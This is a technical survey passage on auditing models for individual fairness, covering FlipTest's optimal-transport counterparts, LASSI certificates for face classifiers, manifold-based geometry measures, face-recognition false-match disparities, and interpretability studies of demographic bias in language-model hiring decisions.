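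Small losses weaken the test. A common loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If *p* falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.01, a ratio of 10, although the model is almost certain in both cases. If *p* falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the ratio is only 1.56, but the decision changes. A few very confident predictions can therefore make the ratios vary widely, which increases V, lowers Tₙ and may let an unfair model pass. An alternative version, which divides the error rate after the moves by the error rate before them, gave almost the same results in the case study.

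If the auditor stops the search too early, it may not reach the people whom the model treats worse, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is fair. But the researchers' bound on the effect of a slightly wrong metric grows exponentially with the stopping time T. The auditor also needs the model's gradients, which usually requires working inside the company that built it.

The procedure does not keep the moving record on the data manifold. Because movement in a sensitive direction adds nothing to the measured distance, the search can move an applicant's record far from any real one, to a combination of features that no one has. A high loss there may reflect only how the model behaves on such records, which is a reason to look for counterparts with a generative model of the data instead.

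## How can a person be compared with a realistic counterpart in another group?

The simplest counterpart for an applicant is the same applicant with a different sensitive attribute. An auditor changes "female" to "male" in the record, leaves every other column alone and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the model uses sex directly.

### Changing only the sensitive attribute

Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, turns this test into a score called discriminative risk, the share of people whose prediction changes:

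discriminative risk = (number of people for whom *f*(*x*, *a*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *ã*)) / *n*.

Here *x* holds a person's other features, *a* the sensitive attributes and *ã* their changed values. The change reassigns members of a disadvantaged group to the privileged group, and members of the privileged group to one of the other groups at random. If the prediction changes for 12 of 200 applicants, the score is 12/200 = 0.06. This method doesn't require choosing a distance, because the two records differ only in the sensitive attributes.

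The score from a sample of *n* people is an unbiased estimate of the score in the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true score exceeds the observed one by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)). For 1,000 people and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.04.

Bian warns that a score of zero is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. Like Xue and colleagues' audit of the COMPAS data, the test misses discrimination that works only through proxies. The ordinary neural network that failed all ten runs of the gradient-flow test would score zero, because its inputs did not include race or sex.

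In Bian's experiments, the change in a model's accuracy when the sensitive attributes changed correlated more closely with discriminative risk than with the three group gaps. This is weak support for the measure, because accuracy cannot change unless some predictions do, and discriminative risk counts those changes in predictions.

The altered record may also describe someone who could not exist. Suppose an employer's data has a column for past maternity leave. Changing a woman's sex to male could produce a man who has taken maternity leave. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) gives a less extreme case, in which a typical man becomes a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. Such records lie off the data manifold. The training data contains few or no records like them, so the model's predictions for them are guesses. Two models could make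 the same predictions for every real applicant and still have different discrimination scores, because their predictions differ for applicants who don't exist.

### Matching one group to another

A more realistic counterpart would differ in the proxies too. One way to construct it is with a causal model, a set of equations for how race or sex affects each of the other features. Kusner and colleagues used causal models in 2017 to define counterfactual fairness, which requires a predictive model to give the same prediction for a person and for the person they would have been in another group. But the equations are rarely known, and wrong ones give misleading counterparts.

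Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, use optimal transport instead, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance. The test has six steps.

1. Take equal numbers of women and men, and choose a cost for pairing any two of them. The researchers add up the absolute differences on each feature and square the total.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost.
3. Run the model on both members of every pair.
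4. Collect the women whose outcome differs from their counterpart's. These form the flipset. The positive flipset contains women whom the model favours over their counterparts, and the negative flipset contains women whom it disfavours.
5. Compare each flipset with women in general, to see which kinds of women it contains.
6. For each flipset, calculate the average difference between the women and their counterparts on every feature, and how consistently the difference goes in one direction. Ranking the features by these figures gives the "transparency report".

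Three women and three men are few enough to match by hand. Suppose a model hires anyone whose scores for work experience and hair length add up to at least 9.

| Person | Experience | Hair length | Total | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 1 | 8 | 9 | Hire |
| Woman B | 3 | 5 | 8 | Reject |
| Woman C | 6 | 6 | 12 | Hire |
| Man D | 3 | 4 | 7 | Reject |
| Man E | 6 | 3 | 9 | Hire |
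| Man F | 9 | 6 | 15 | Hire |

A and D differ by 2 on experience and 4 on hair length, so their squared distance is (2 + 4)² = 36. The same calculation gives the squared distances for the other pairs.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 25 | 49 |
| C | 25 | 9 | 9 |

Of the six possible matchings, the one that pairs A with D, B with E and C with F has the lowest total, 70. The next lowest total is 94.

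The model hires two of the three women and two of the three men, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But it hires A and rejects her counterpart, D, and it rejects B and hires her counterpart, E. A has less experience than D and much longer hair, which suggests that the model hired her because of her hair. B has longer hair than E but half the experience, which suggests that the model rejected her for inexperience.

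B's nearest man is D, at a distance of 1, and the model rejects both of them. The matching pairs D with A because every other man is much farther from A. Whether B appears in the flipset therefore depends on who else is in the sample, and a nearest-neighbour comparison would not have included her.

Black and colleagues prove that the positive and negative flipsets are the same size exactly when demographic parity holds in the sample. If the model hires both people in *b* of the pairs, the positive flipset contains (women hired − *b*) people and the negative flipset contains (men hired − *b*). The difference in size is therefore the number of women hired minus the number of men hired, under any one-to-one matching, even a random one. This difference gives no information beyond the demographic parity gap. FlipTest does add the total number of flips and the identity of the people involved, both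 of which depend on the choice of cost function.

### Approximating the match

An exact matching is slow to compute for large groups and gives no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. A person's counterpart can also change a great deal with a different sample. Black and colleagues therefore train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one generates artificial records and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes a woman's record and produces a man's. Its training penalises records that don't resemble real men's, and it penalises larger changes to the woman's record more heavily. The counterpart is artificial but should lie close to the men's data.

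The approximation creates some flips of its own. To count them, the researchers tested a model that used only features with the same distribution in both groups. A perfect map would have left those features unchanged and produced no flips, but the GAN produced 315 among 10,000 people, or about 3%.

### What FlipTest found

One case study uses artificial data with two features, work experience and hair length. The model was trained to equalise hiring rates between women and men, and on a test set of 10,000 of each, it hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men. FlipTest still found 1,215 women whom the model hired while rejecting their male counterparts, and 715 whom it rejected while hiring theirs. These two groups make up 19% of the women, far more than the 3% that noise produced in the control.

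The 715 women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The 1,215 women had longer hair and less experience, and their hair was 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts'. The model's weights confirm the explanation, since hair length had slightly more weight than experience (1.4 against 1.2). The model had raised the hiring rate for women by favoring long hair, which disadvantaged short-haired women and most men. Discriminative risk would have been zero because sex was not an input.

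The exact counts are less reliable. With a perfect matching, the flipsets would have differed in size by about 300, the gap in hiring, but they differed by 500. A second GAN, which mapped men to women, gave flipsets of 1,075 and 774, a difference of 301.

Another case study used arrest records that Chicago collected to identify people likely to be involved in violent crime. Black and colleagues deliberately built a biased model that relied on age and narcotics arrests, which correlate with race in this data. It labelled 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it labelled low risk. The reverse was true for only 4 people. Narcotics arrests ranked first in the transparency report. The test recovered a bias that the researchers had planted, which is useful evidence that it works, but comparing group rates would also have pointed to a problem here.

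The researchers also compared FlipTest with Kusner and colleagues' causal model, using a classifier that predicts whether law students will finish in the top half of their class. FlipTest produced 835 flips and the causal model 811. All were Black students whom the classifier placed in the bottom half but whose white counterparts it placed in the top half. Black and colleagues call the results "nearly identical". However, the classifier placed no Black student in the top half, so each total was the number of white counterparts it placed there. The two methods could therefore have paired individual students quite differently and still produced similar totals.

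In a final example, two tools give different results because they compare different people. The data is artificial. One group tends to have more prior arrests than the other, and the model labels people with more arrests as high risk. FairTest, an earlier tool, compares people with similar numbers of arrests, so the disparity shrank in every subgroup it examined. FlipTest pairs people according to their position within their own group, so it may pair someone with three arrests with someone who has one. It found 2,572 flips among 10,000 people, all in the same direction. FairTest's result is more relevant if arrests are a good guide to future crime, because people with the same number of arrests should then be compared. But if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, three arrests in that group may be equivalent to one in the other, which would make FlipTest's result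 more relevant.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues match people by their outcomes instead of their features. In their invented example, a college gives every applicant from one school a 25% chance of admission, and admits the top quarter from another school and rejects the rest. The admission rates are equal, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities is well above zero. An auditor needs those probabilities to detect the difference. If the auditor has only the final decisions, the distance is zero, because both schools have one admission for every three rejections.

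### When transport agrees with a causal model

A transport map pairs people in two existing groups. It does not necessarily show the record a person would have had in the other group, and Black and colleagues do not claim that a flip proves causation.

The two do agree in some cases. Suppose a law student's test score is

*x* = *b* + *ws* + *u*,

where *s* is 1 for white students and 0 for Black students, *w* is the effect of race, and *u* stands for everything else about the student and is independent of race. To find a Black student's causal counterpart, we keep *u* and change *s*, which adds *w* to the score. Now consider transport. Any map that turns one group's scores into the other's must raise the average by *w*. With a squared cost, unequal changes cost more than equal ones with the same average, so the cheapest map also adds *w* to every score. De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal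 transport with squared straight-line distance gives the same counterparts as certain causal models, including the common linear ones of this kind.

On real law school records, the two methods gave fairly similar results but made different errors. The linear causal model gave some students a grade average above the maximum of 4.0. Transport stayed within the range of the data but gave poor matches for unusual students, because the data included few others like them.

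On a dataset of body measurements, transport mapped a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. She is believable and, like him, tall for her sex. Changing only his sex would have produced an implausible woman of 190 cm and 80 kg. We cannot tell from the data whether he would have had the mapped woman's measurements if he had been a woman.

Suppose three women score 1, 2 and 3 on a test and three men score 4, 5 and 6. Transport adds 3 to each woman's score. But perhaps the woman who scored 1 would have scored 6 as a man, and the woman who scored 3 would have scored 4. Both accounts produce the same set of men's scores, so we could not determine which is right from any amount of data on the two groups. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) points out that two groups with continuous features have infinitely many transport maps between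 them, and that choosing one as the counterfactual rests on untestable assumptions.

Three reasonable methods can match a person with a counterpart in another group. One is optimal transport with squared distance. Another preserves each person's rank within their group, using a definition of rank that covers several features. The third maps the features one at a time, in a chosen order. All three give the same match when there is a single feature, but they can disagree when there are more. An auditor who changes only the method could therefore find a different flipset, the set of people whose outcome from the model changes when they are replaced by their counterpart.

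### Using part of a causal model

Recent work adds some causal knowledge to the transport map. *Sequential transport* requires a diagram of which features affect which others, but not the equations relating them. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) applies it to the study of causal pathways. Suppose race affects the district where people live, and both affect their savings. The method first maps an applicant's district, for example from the 30th percentile of district income in one group to the 30th percentile in the other. It then maps savings among people in comparable districts. If the applicant has more savings than 60% of people in their own group who live in similar districts, the counterpart has more savings than 60% of people in the other group who live in districts like the new one. The result still depends on the diagram. If savings determine where people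 can afford to live, the method should map savings before district.

Categories are harder to transport than numbers because there is no obvious distance between "married" and "divorced". *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) treats categories as compositional data (lists of shares that add up to 1), which allows gradual movement from one category to another.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) allows each person to have several possible counterparts. It assumes that a hidden variable, V, can be calculated from a person's record and group. In the law school example, V might be knowledge of the law. The method finds a student's counterparts by calculating V, changing the student's group, and drawing new features at random from people in the new group with the same V. Under this causal model, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic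 parity among people with the same V. An auditor could then test for it with ordinary group statistics, if the assumed V is correct.

### Counterparts for photographs

A photograph does not record skin tone as a separate variable, and comparing pixels is a poor way to judge whether two faces are similar. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) constructs counterparts with a generative model. Its method, LASSI, uses Glow, a neural network that can convert a photograph into a list of numbers and back without loss.

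1. Encode the photograph as a latent list, *z*.
2. Find a direction, *v*, for the sensitive attribute. The simplest method takes the average latent list of photographs with the attribute and subtracts the average of those without it.
3. Move along that direction to *z* + *tv*, for every *t* between −ε and ε.
4. Decode the results into photographs.

The points in the third step lie on a straight line in the latent space, but the photographs decoded from them lie on a curve in the space of images. A face might gradually become paler along this curve while its expression stays the same.

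An auditor can use these photographs to test any image classifier. Peychev and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier that predicts whether someone is smiling at nine points along the skin-tone line. The classifier gave the same answer at all nine points for only 75% of the test faces. Such a test can miss changes in the answer between the sampled points, which is why LASSI provides certificates.

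The idea comes from earlier work on tabular data. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) define similarity with a written rule. For example, two people might count as similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and are close on every numerical one. They then prove that a model makes the same decision for everyone who is similar to a given person. Their training method increased the number of people with such a proof by up to 72.6%.

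LASSI does the same for the line of altered photographs. It trains a network to give all the photographs on a line nearly the same internal representation, then calculates two distances from the results of adding random noise many times. The first is an upper limit on how far any photograph on the line can be from the original in the representation. The second is a distance from the original within which the classifier's decision cannot change. If the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.7, every photograph on the line must get the same decision, and LASSI issues a certificate. With the researchers' settings, each certificate holds with probability at least 98.9%.

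The table shows the share of test photographs that received certificates. The middle column is for a model trained on additional photographs from the same lines but without LASSI's other steps.

| Prediction and sensitive attribute | Ordinary training | Extra photographs | LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% |
| Smiling, heavy makeup | 0.4% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Age in three bands, race | 0.0% | 0.6% | 90.8% |

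Peychev and colleagues report a gain in certified fairness of "up to 90%", measured in percentage points, which appears in the last row. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on the task in that row and hardly changed on the other two.

The gain in certificates, from 0.6% to 98.0%, is much larger than the change in the models' behaviour, because a model without a certificate may still treat all the photographs on a line alike. When the researchers checked only the two ends of each skin-tone line, the ordinary model gave both the same prediction as the original photograph for 78.4% of faces, compared with 99.6% for LASSI.

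The certification results also depend on how the direction is chosen. Peychev and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier for pale skin in the latent space and moved at right angles to its boundary. With this method, 34.0% of faces were certified for the ordinary model, 90.3% for the one with extra photographs and 98.8% for LASSI.

### What a certificate covers when the generator is biased

A certificate covers the photographs that the generator produces along one line, so any error in how the generator represents differences in skin tone also affects the certificate. Only 4.3% of the training photographs in the smiling experiments had the label "pale skin", and the simplest direction includes every average difference between those photographs and the rest. If the people labelled pale were also more often blond or brightly lit, moving along the line would change hair and lighting too.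 The certificate would then guarantee equal treatment across that mixture of changes, but might not cover a change in skin tone alone.

A generator trained on few dark-skinned faces could also generate them poorly. A classifier might then treat the generated faces fairly but real dark-skinned people unfairly, and the certificate would still be mathematically correct. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may encode biases in its data, and that the line may miss some photographs a person would consider similar.

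Computer-drawn shapes provide a test of whether LASSI's certificates carry over to real counterparts, because the true image at each of 15 orientations is available. LASSI certified 81.3% of the test images. The classifier gave inconsistent answers across the true orientations for only 0.3% of the test images, none of which LASSI had certified. The same check is not possible on the face data, which contains no photographs of the same person with different skin colours.

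## What can the shape of a model's representations show?

The methods described so far compare particular records, such as an applicant and a nearest neighbour or a generated counterpart. Some researchers instead study the whole surface on which a model places people, and ask whether it stretches or bends differently for different groups.

Comparing average outcomes can miss a difference in how a model rewards skill in two groups. Suppose a model represents each employee's skill as a number from 0 to 1 and decodes it into a salary. As skill goes from 0 to 1, a man's salary rises steadily from $40,000 to $80,000 and a woman's from $50,000 to $70,000. If skill is spread evenly in both groups, the average salary is $60,000 in each, but the same gain in skill raises a man's salary by twice as much. The pullback metric captures this difference because it measures a step in latent space by the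 length of the resulting change in data space.

### Causal Manifold Fairness

Rathore's method, Causal Manifold Fairness, is designed to remove such differences. It assumes that each record *x* results from a person's intrinsic qualities, *u*, and a sensitive attribute, *a*. The counterfactual record, *x̃*, is what the same *u* would have produced with a different *a*. An autoencoder's encoder, E, maps *x* and *x̃* to latent vectors *z* and *z̃*.

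The method compares the decoder's geometry at *z* and *z̃*. The pullback metric, G, describes stretching. The Hessian, H, describes bending. For each feature *k*, Hₖ is a table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which the feature's slopes change as the latent numbers change. In a fair representation, on Rathore's definition, G and H stay the same when the sensitive attribute changes. Training minimises

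loss = L_task + L_align + λL_geo,

L_align = ‖E(*x*) − E(*x̃*)‖²,

L_geo = the average of ‖G(*z*) − G(*z̃*)‖ + β × (sum over *k* of ‖Hₖ(*z*) − Hₖ(*z̃*)‖).

L_task combines the error in reconstructing the record with the error in predicting the label. L_align penalises the distance between the two latent lists, and L_geo penalises differences in geometry. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and λ and β are weights.

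Rathore tested the method on an artificial spiral, similar to the rolled sheet of paper. The simulation draws *u* evenly between 0 and 4π and calculates two of each record's three coordinates as

*x*₁ = *wu* cos *u* and *x*₂ = *wu* sin *u*, where *w* = 1 + 0.5*a*.

Setting *a* = 1 in these formulas only multiplies both coordinates by 1.5, which widens the gap between the spiral's turns from about 6.3 to 9.4. The paper instead describes the spiral as tighter and more twisted.

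| | Ordinary autoencoder | Causal Manifold Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Metric error (difference in G) | 16.387 | 0.018 |
| Curvature error (difference in H) | 4.317 | 0.046 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.070 | 0.754 |
| Accuracy in predicting the label | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The metric error falls about 910-fold and the curvature error about 94-fold, although Rathore reports a reduction of about 1,000-fold in both geometric errors. Reconstruction gets worse because nearly the same latent list now represents two records. Someone with *u* = 10 is 10 units from the centre of the spiral in one group and 15 in the other, but a shared list can decode to only one distance, such as 12.5. Rathore considers the worse reconstruction necessary, arguing that the ordinary model "cheats" by using the sensitive attribute to reconstruct the record.

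It isn't clear that the geometric term, L_geo, produced the improvement. The decoder receives only the latent list, not the sensitive attribute. If the encoder gives a person and their counterfactual the same list, G and H are identical for both, whatever the shape of the surface. L_align alone pushes the encoder towards giving them the same list, and Rathore reports no run without L_geo.

The geometric errors also depend on the units of the latent space. If we made every latent number 30 times as large and adjusted the rest of the model to match, the decoded records and predictions would stay the same, but both errors would fall 900-fold. A linear decoder has the same G everywhere and a Hessian of zero, so both errors would be zero even if all the men were at one end of the latent space and all the women at the other.

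The ordinary autoencoder's results suggest that a model can treat people equally even when its geometry is unequal. The paper indicates that *u* determines the label, so a person and their counterfactual should have the same correct label. Since the ordinary model had an accuracy of 1.000, it seems to have given both the same prediction, despite a metric error of 16.387.

The simulation can produce exact counterfactuals because *u* is known. For real applicants, an auditor would have to estimate the counterfactuals with a causal model or a transport map, and any error in the estimates would also affect the geometric comparison.

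### Curvature and accuracy

Curvature can also be measured without counterfactuals. In *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs*, Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023) took networks that classify images and collected, for each class of object, such as cats or trucks, the lists of numbers that a network computed in its last hidden layer, just before the output. They treated each list as a point, called the surface formed by these points a perceptual manifold, and estimated its curvature in five steps.

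1. Take a point and its 40 nearest neighbours in the same class.
2. Find the directions in which the neighbours vary. Treat the one with the least variation above zero as pointing away from the surface, and the others as running along it.
3. Fit a quadratic surface, such as a bowl or a saddle, to the neighbours' heights.
4. Calculate the determinant of the table of fitted coefficients. This is the estimated Gaussian curvature at that point.
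5. Average the result over every point in the class.

For two directions *s* and *t* along the surface, the fitted height is ½(θ₁₁*s*² + 2θ₁₂*st* + θ₂₂*t*²) and the Gaussian curvature is θ₁₁θ₂₂ − θ₁₂². On a sphere of radius 2, θ₁₁ and θ₂₂ are 0.5 and θ₁₂ is 0, so the curvature is 0.25. A rolled sheet of paper bends in one direction but is straight in the other, so its Gaussian curvature is zero however tightly we roll it. Gaussian curvature therefore does not capture the bending that makes straight-line distance misleading on the scroll.

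The estimate is also poorly determined when a layer has hundreds of features. Forty neighbours will typically vary in about 39 directions, which leaves 38 directions along the surface. That means fitting 741 coefficients to 40 heights, so many different surfaces would fit equally well.

Even so, Ma and colleagues found that classes with higher estimated curvature tended to have lower accuracy. They trained 13 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN, which contains digits from house numbers. The correlation was most consistent on CIFAR-100, where the number of classes makes a chance result less likely. Only curvature in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy reliably.

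The researchers then added a penalty for high and unequal curvature during training. The penalty reduced the differences in accuracy between classes and raised one network's overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.6% to 77.1%. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, although it might have helped in some other way.

"Fairness" in this work means equal accuracy across object classes. A network that recognises trucks better than cats is unfair in this sense, but it hasn't discriminated against anyone. An auditor could calculate a separate curvature for each racial group, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether these curvatures would predict differences in how a model treats people.

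### The harmonic measure inside a network

Bian and colleagues tried HFM on the hidden features of a small neural network, with layers of 256 and 64 units. They calculated D from the original features and recorded labels as usual. For D_f, they kept the predictions but replaced the features with the network's internal representation. Compared with ordinary HFM scores, the new scores correlated more closely with the change in accuracy when the sensitive attributes were altered.

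HFM ordinarily deletes the sensitive attributes before measuring distances, but a network that receives them as inputs can still encode them in its hidden layers. If the network relies on them heavily, the groups may lie farther apart in those layers, and altering the attributes should also affect accuracy more.

But the score now divides a distance in one space by a distance in another. Multiplying the last hidden layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but can make D_f ten times as large, which raises a base-ten score by 1. The sign of the score therefore no longer indicates whether the model added bias. Calculating both distances on the hidden features would at least put them in the same units.

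### When a different representation leads to a different decision

Even a well-measured difference inside a model may have no effect on its decisions. Suppose the last step of a lending model multiplies each latent number in *z* by a weight in *w* and adds the results to get a score, *w* · *z*. If changing the sensitive attribute changes *z* by δ, the score changes by *w* · δ. With two latent numbers and weights of 1 and 0, a change in the second number doesn't affect the score.

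| Two applicants' latent lists | Distance apart | Scores | Decisions with a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0) and (0.40, 5) | 5 | 0.40 and 0.40 | Both refused |
| (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0) | 0.02 | 0.49 and 0.51 | One refused, one approved |

A difference in representation changes the decision only if it moves the score across the cutoff. In a deep network, a difference along a given direction can also affect later layers in some contexts but not others, so an auditor has to test the effect on decisions directly.

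### Face recognition

The connection is closest in face recognition, where the system makes its decisions by comparing distances. It converts each photograph into an embedding, which is a point on a sphere, and reports a match if two embeddings are close enough. If the embeddings of different people are closer together in one group than in another, using the same cutoff for both produces more false matches in the first group.

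*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin et al., 2026) found this pattern in four existing systems. At a cutoff where one in 1,000 pairs of white strangers matched falsely, the rates for African, Asian and Indian faces were between 4.8 and 8.8 per 1,000, and embeddings in these groups were more crowded. The researchers then adjusted each comparison for crowding, which they estimated from a face's 128 nearest neighbours in a reference set balanced by race and gender. The rates fell to between 0.4 and 1.7 per 1,000 without a loss of overall recognition accuracy.

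This is good evidence that crowding contributes to the disparity, because correcting for it changed the decisions. But the correction needs careful tuning. With 10 neighbours instead of 128, the false match rates for the other groups fell to 0.03 per 1,000 or less in the two systems tested, so white people would have faced false matches at least 30 times as often as those groups.

The result also depends on which distances the auditor examines. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) distinguishes the cluster of one person's photographs from the arrangement of different people's clusters. Bultygov and colleagues found that individual people's clusters were similarly dense across racial groups, but the spacing between different people's clusters differed by race. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) likewise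 found that ethnicity had a small effect on three cluster statistics and a medium effect on a fourth, while pose and image quality had larger effects. An auditor who looked only within clusters could therefore miss the spacing between them, which produces most of the false matches.

### Language models

A language model performs many steps between representing a person and giving an answer. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether the representation affects the answer in Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The study compared the distances between 169 demographic groups inside the model with the differences between those groups' answers in American opinion surveys. After correction for choosing the best location in the model, the correlation was 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

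The model made little use of this information. Replacing the whole identity in a prompt moved the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37. Robbani also copied internal activations from one group's prompts into another's, and the effect was clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology, where the internal distances matched the surveys relatively poorly. The accuracy of the internal distances was therefore a poor predictor of where the model would use group identity.

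Hiring tests give a similar result. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, identified a direction in three small models that separated statements by experts from statements by novices. How far a person's representation lay along it gave an expertise score. Pushing the representation along this direction changed hiring decisions. One model hired 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% after a push towards expertise and 24.8% after a push the other way. The researchers report that expertise scores also varied with demographic attributes, but they found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. (The evidence on race and gender is less clear than this suggests, because one figure caption reports no significant differences for either.)

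These findings are compatible because a deliberate push can be much larger than the difference between groups. A small difference in the expertise score won't change the decision for a candidate far from the cutoff, but it could for a borderline candidate or with a different prompt.

How much bias a model shows can depend on the prompt. In an earlier study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when models assessed résumés in a simple setting. When they added details such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. They then located directions associated with race and gender in the open models and, at every layer, moved each representation to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced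 the differences to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

This intervention is strong evidence that the representations influenced the decisions. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though the race direction came from separate, artificial data. Fuentes and Mueller's prompt contained only a role, a résumé and a hiring question, so equal hiring rates with that prompt don't guarantee equal rates in a more realistic setting.

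A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) selected individual units associated with race and ethnicity from the last four layers of three language models and forced their activations to be strongly negative. Some biased predictions changed, but substantial effects remained. The models spread the relevant information across many units, so others could still carry it. Similarly, Robbani changed only one layer at a time, so those null results do not rule out that the model uses group identity through several layers at once.

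## What must be true for the distances to mean anything?

An auditor can compute a distance between two groups whatever the data look like. That distance is evidence about how a model treats people only if several assumptions hold about the shape of the data, the sample, the features, and what those features leave out. The auditor can check most of these assumptions at least partly.

### A surface to measure along

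Graph distances and pullback metrics assume that the data lie on a manifold. Taken literally, this assumption rules out almost nothing. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (Liu, Li and Li, 2026) proves that for any finite set of distances, there is a smooth two-dimensional surface that reproduces them to within any margin we choose. We can picture such a surface by joining every pair of applicants with a curved wire of the right length, so that no two wires cross, and covering the wires with a thin skin. For 200 applicants, this takes 19,900 wires and produces a surface with 19,701 handles like that of a teacup, which fits the distances almost perfectly but gives us no information about the applicants.

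The hypothesis has content only if it rules such surfaces out. The usual way to do this is to limit the manifold's volume and set a minimum for its reach. The reach is the largest distance *r* such that every point closer than *r* to the surface has a single nearest point on it. On a scroll with layers 1 centimetre apart, a point midway between two layers has two nearest points, so the reach is at most half a centimetre. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) describes a test by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan for manifolds of fixed dimension with limits on volume and reach. But Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* that the published test omits the values of key constants, so nobody can run it.

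Robinson and colleagues built a test that can be run in practice and applied it to four older language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a point. The test counts how many other tokens lie within a given radius of a token as the radius grows. The slope of the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of the radius estimates the dimension. On a manifold without edges, this slope should stay constant for any radius below the reach. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold near that token.

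| Model | Tokens | Tokens at which the test rejected a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

That is about one token in a thousand, which is close to what the test's threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance without a correction for the number of tokens. Robinson and colleagues report correcting for this. In any case, the smallest p-value for each model, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, would remain significant after a correction, so at least a few of the irregularities are probably real. That is enough to reject the strict hypothesis, but it doesn't show that most of the space is irregular.

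The estimated dimension also varied widely from token to token, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In Mistral7B, a quarter of the tokens had an estimate of 9 or less and another quarter had 220 or more. Some of this variation may be estimation error. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) tried two standard estimators on artificial data of known dimension. Both got a large share of the points right without noise, but their accuracy fell quickly to zero with added noise. The dimension can vary in other data too. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found quite different estimates for different classes of image in the same dataset.

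A test can reject the manifold hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Robinson and colleagues say that a failure to reject is uninformative. Their test also depends on a reach they estimated by inspecting plots. Choi (2026) studies what noisy data can justify in *Manifold Hypothesis*, and states that a check on finite data does not establish the geometric conditions needed to recover the true dimension.

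Robinson and colleagues warn that geodesic distances between tokens may be very unstable and may not match any difference in meaning. An auditor who measures geodesic distances between people inside a language model should take that warning seriously, although the study tested the model's input vocabulary and not its representations of people. Measures that use ambient distance, such as HFM, don't need a manifold. For other measures, the auditor can check whether the conclusion depends on the manifold by repeating the assessment with ambient distances and with several graphs.

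### Tables full of categories

The manifold hypothesis relies on features constraining one another, so it cannot hold when they are independent, as *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) notes. An independent feature, such as the day of the week on which someone applied, adds a dimension of its own.

Categorical features raise a more basic difficulty because they have no values between categories. Suppose every feature is categorical. With one yes-or-no column per category, people who differ on one feature are 1.41 apart, as before, and people who differ on *j* features are √(2*j*) apart. A person's only neighbours within a radius of 1.4 are exact duplicates, but a radius of 1.42 also includes everyone who differs on a single feature. An estimate of dimension based on how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius is therefore zero at first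 and then jumps, and neither value describes a surface.

Graph distance also loses its usual meaning. If we link only people who differ on one feature, a route between two people who differ on eight has at least eight links and a total length of at least 11.3, compared with 4 in a straight line. The 11.3 is just the number of differences multiplied by 1.41, the length of each link, so the longer distance isn't evidence of curvature.

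Researchers often assume a smooth manifold anyway. *Harpoon* (2026), a method for generating artificial tables, assumes that encoded records lie on one and concedes that this "may be suboptimal". The assumption is reasonable for a generator because we can judge a generator by its output. We can't check a fairness assessment that way, so for a mostly categorical table it is safer to report which features two people differ on than to report a geodesic distance.

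### Enough people in every group

Even with a perfect manifold, an auditor who has too few records will overestimate the distance between groups. For *n* people spread evenly over a surface of intrinsic dimension *d*, the typical distance from any point to the nearest of them is

*c* × *n*^(−1/*d*),

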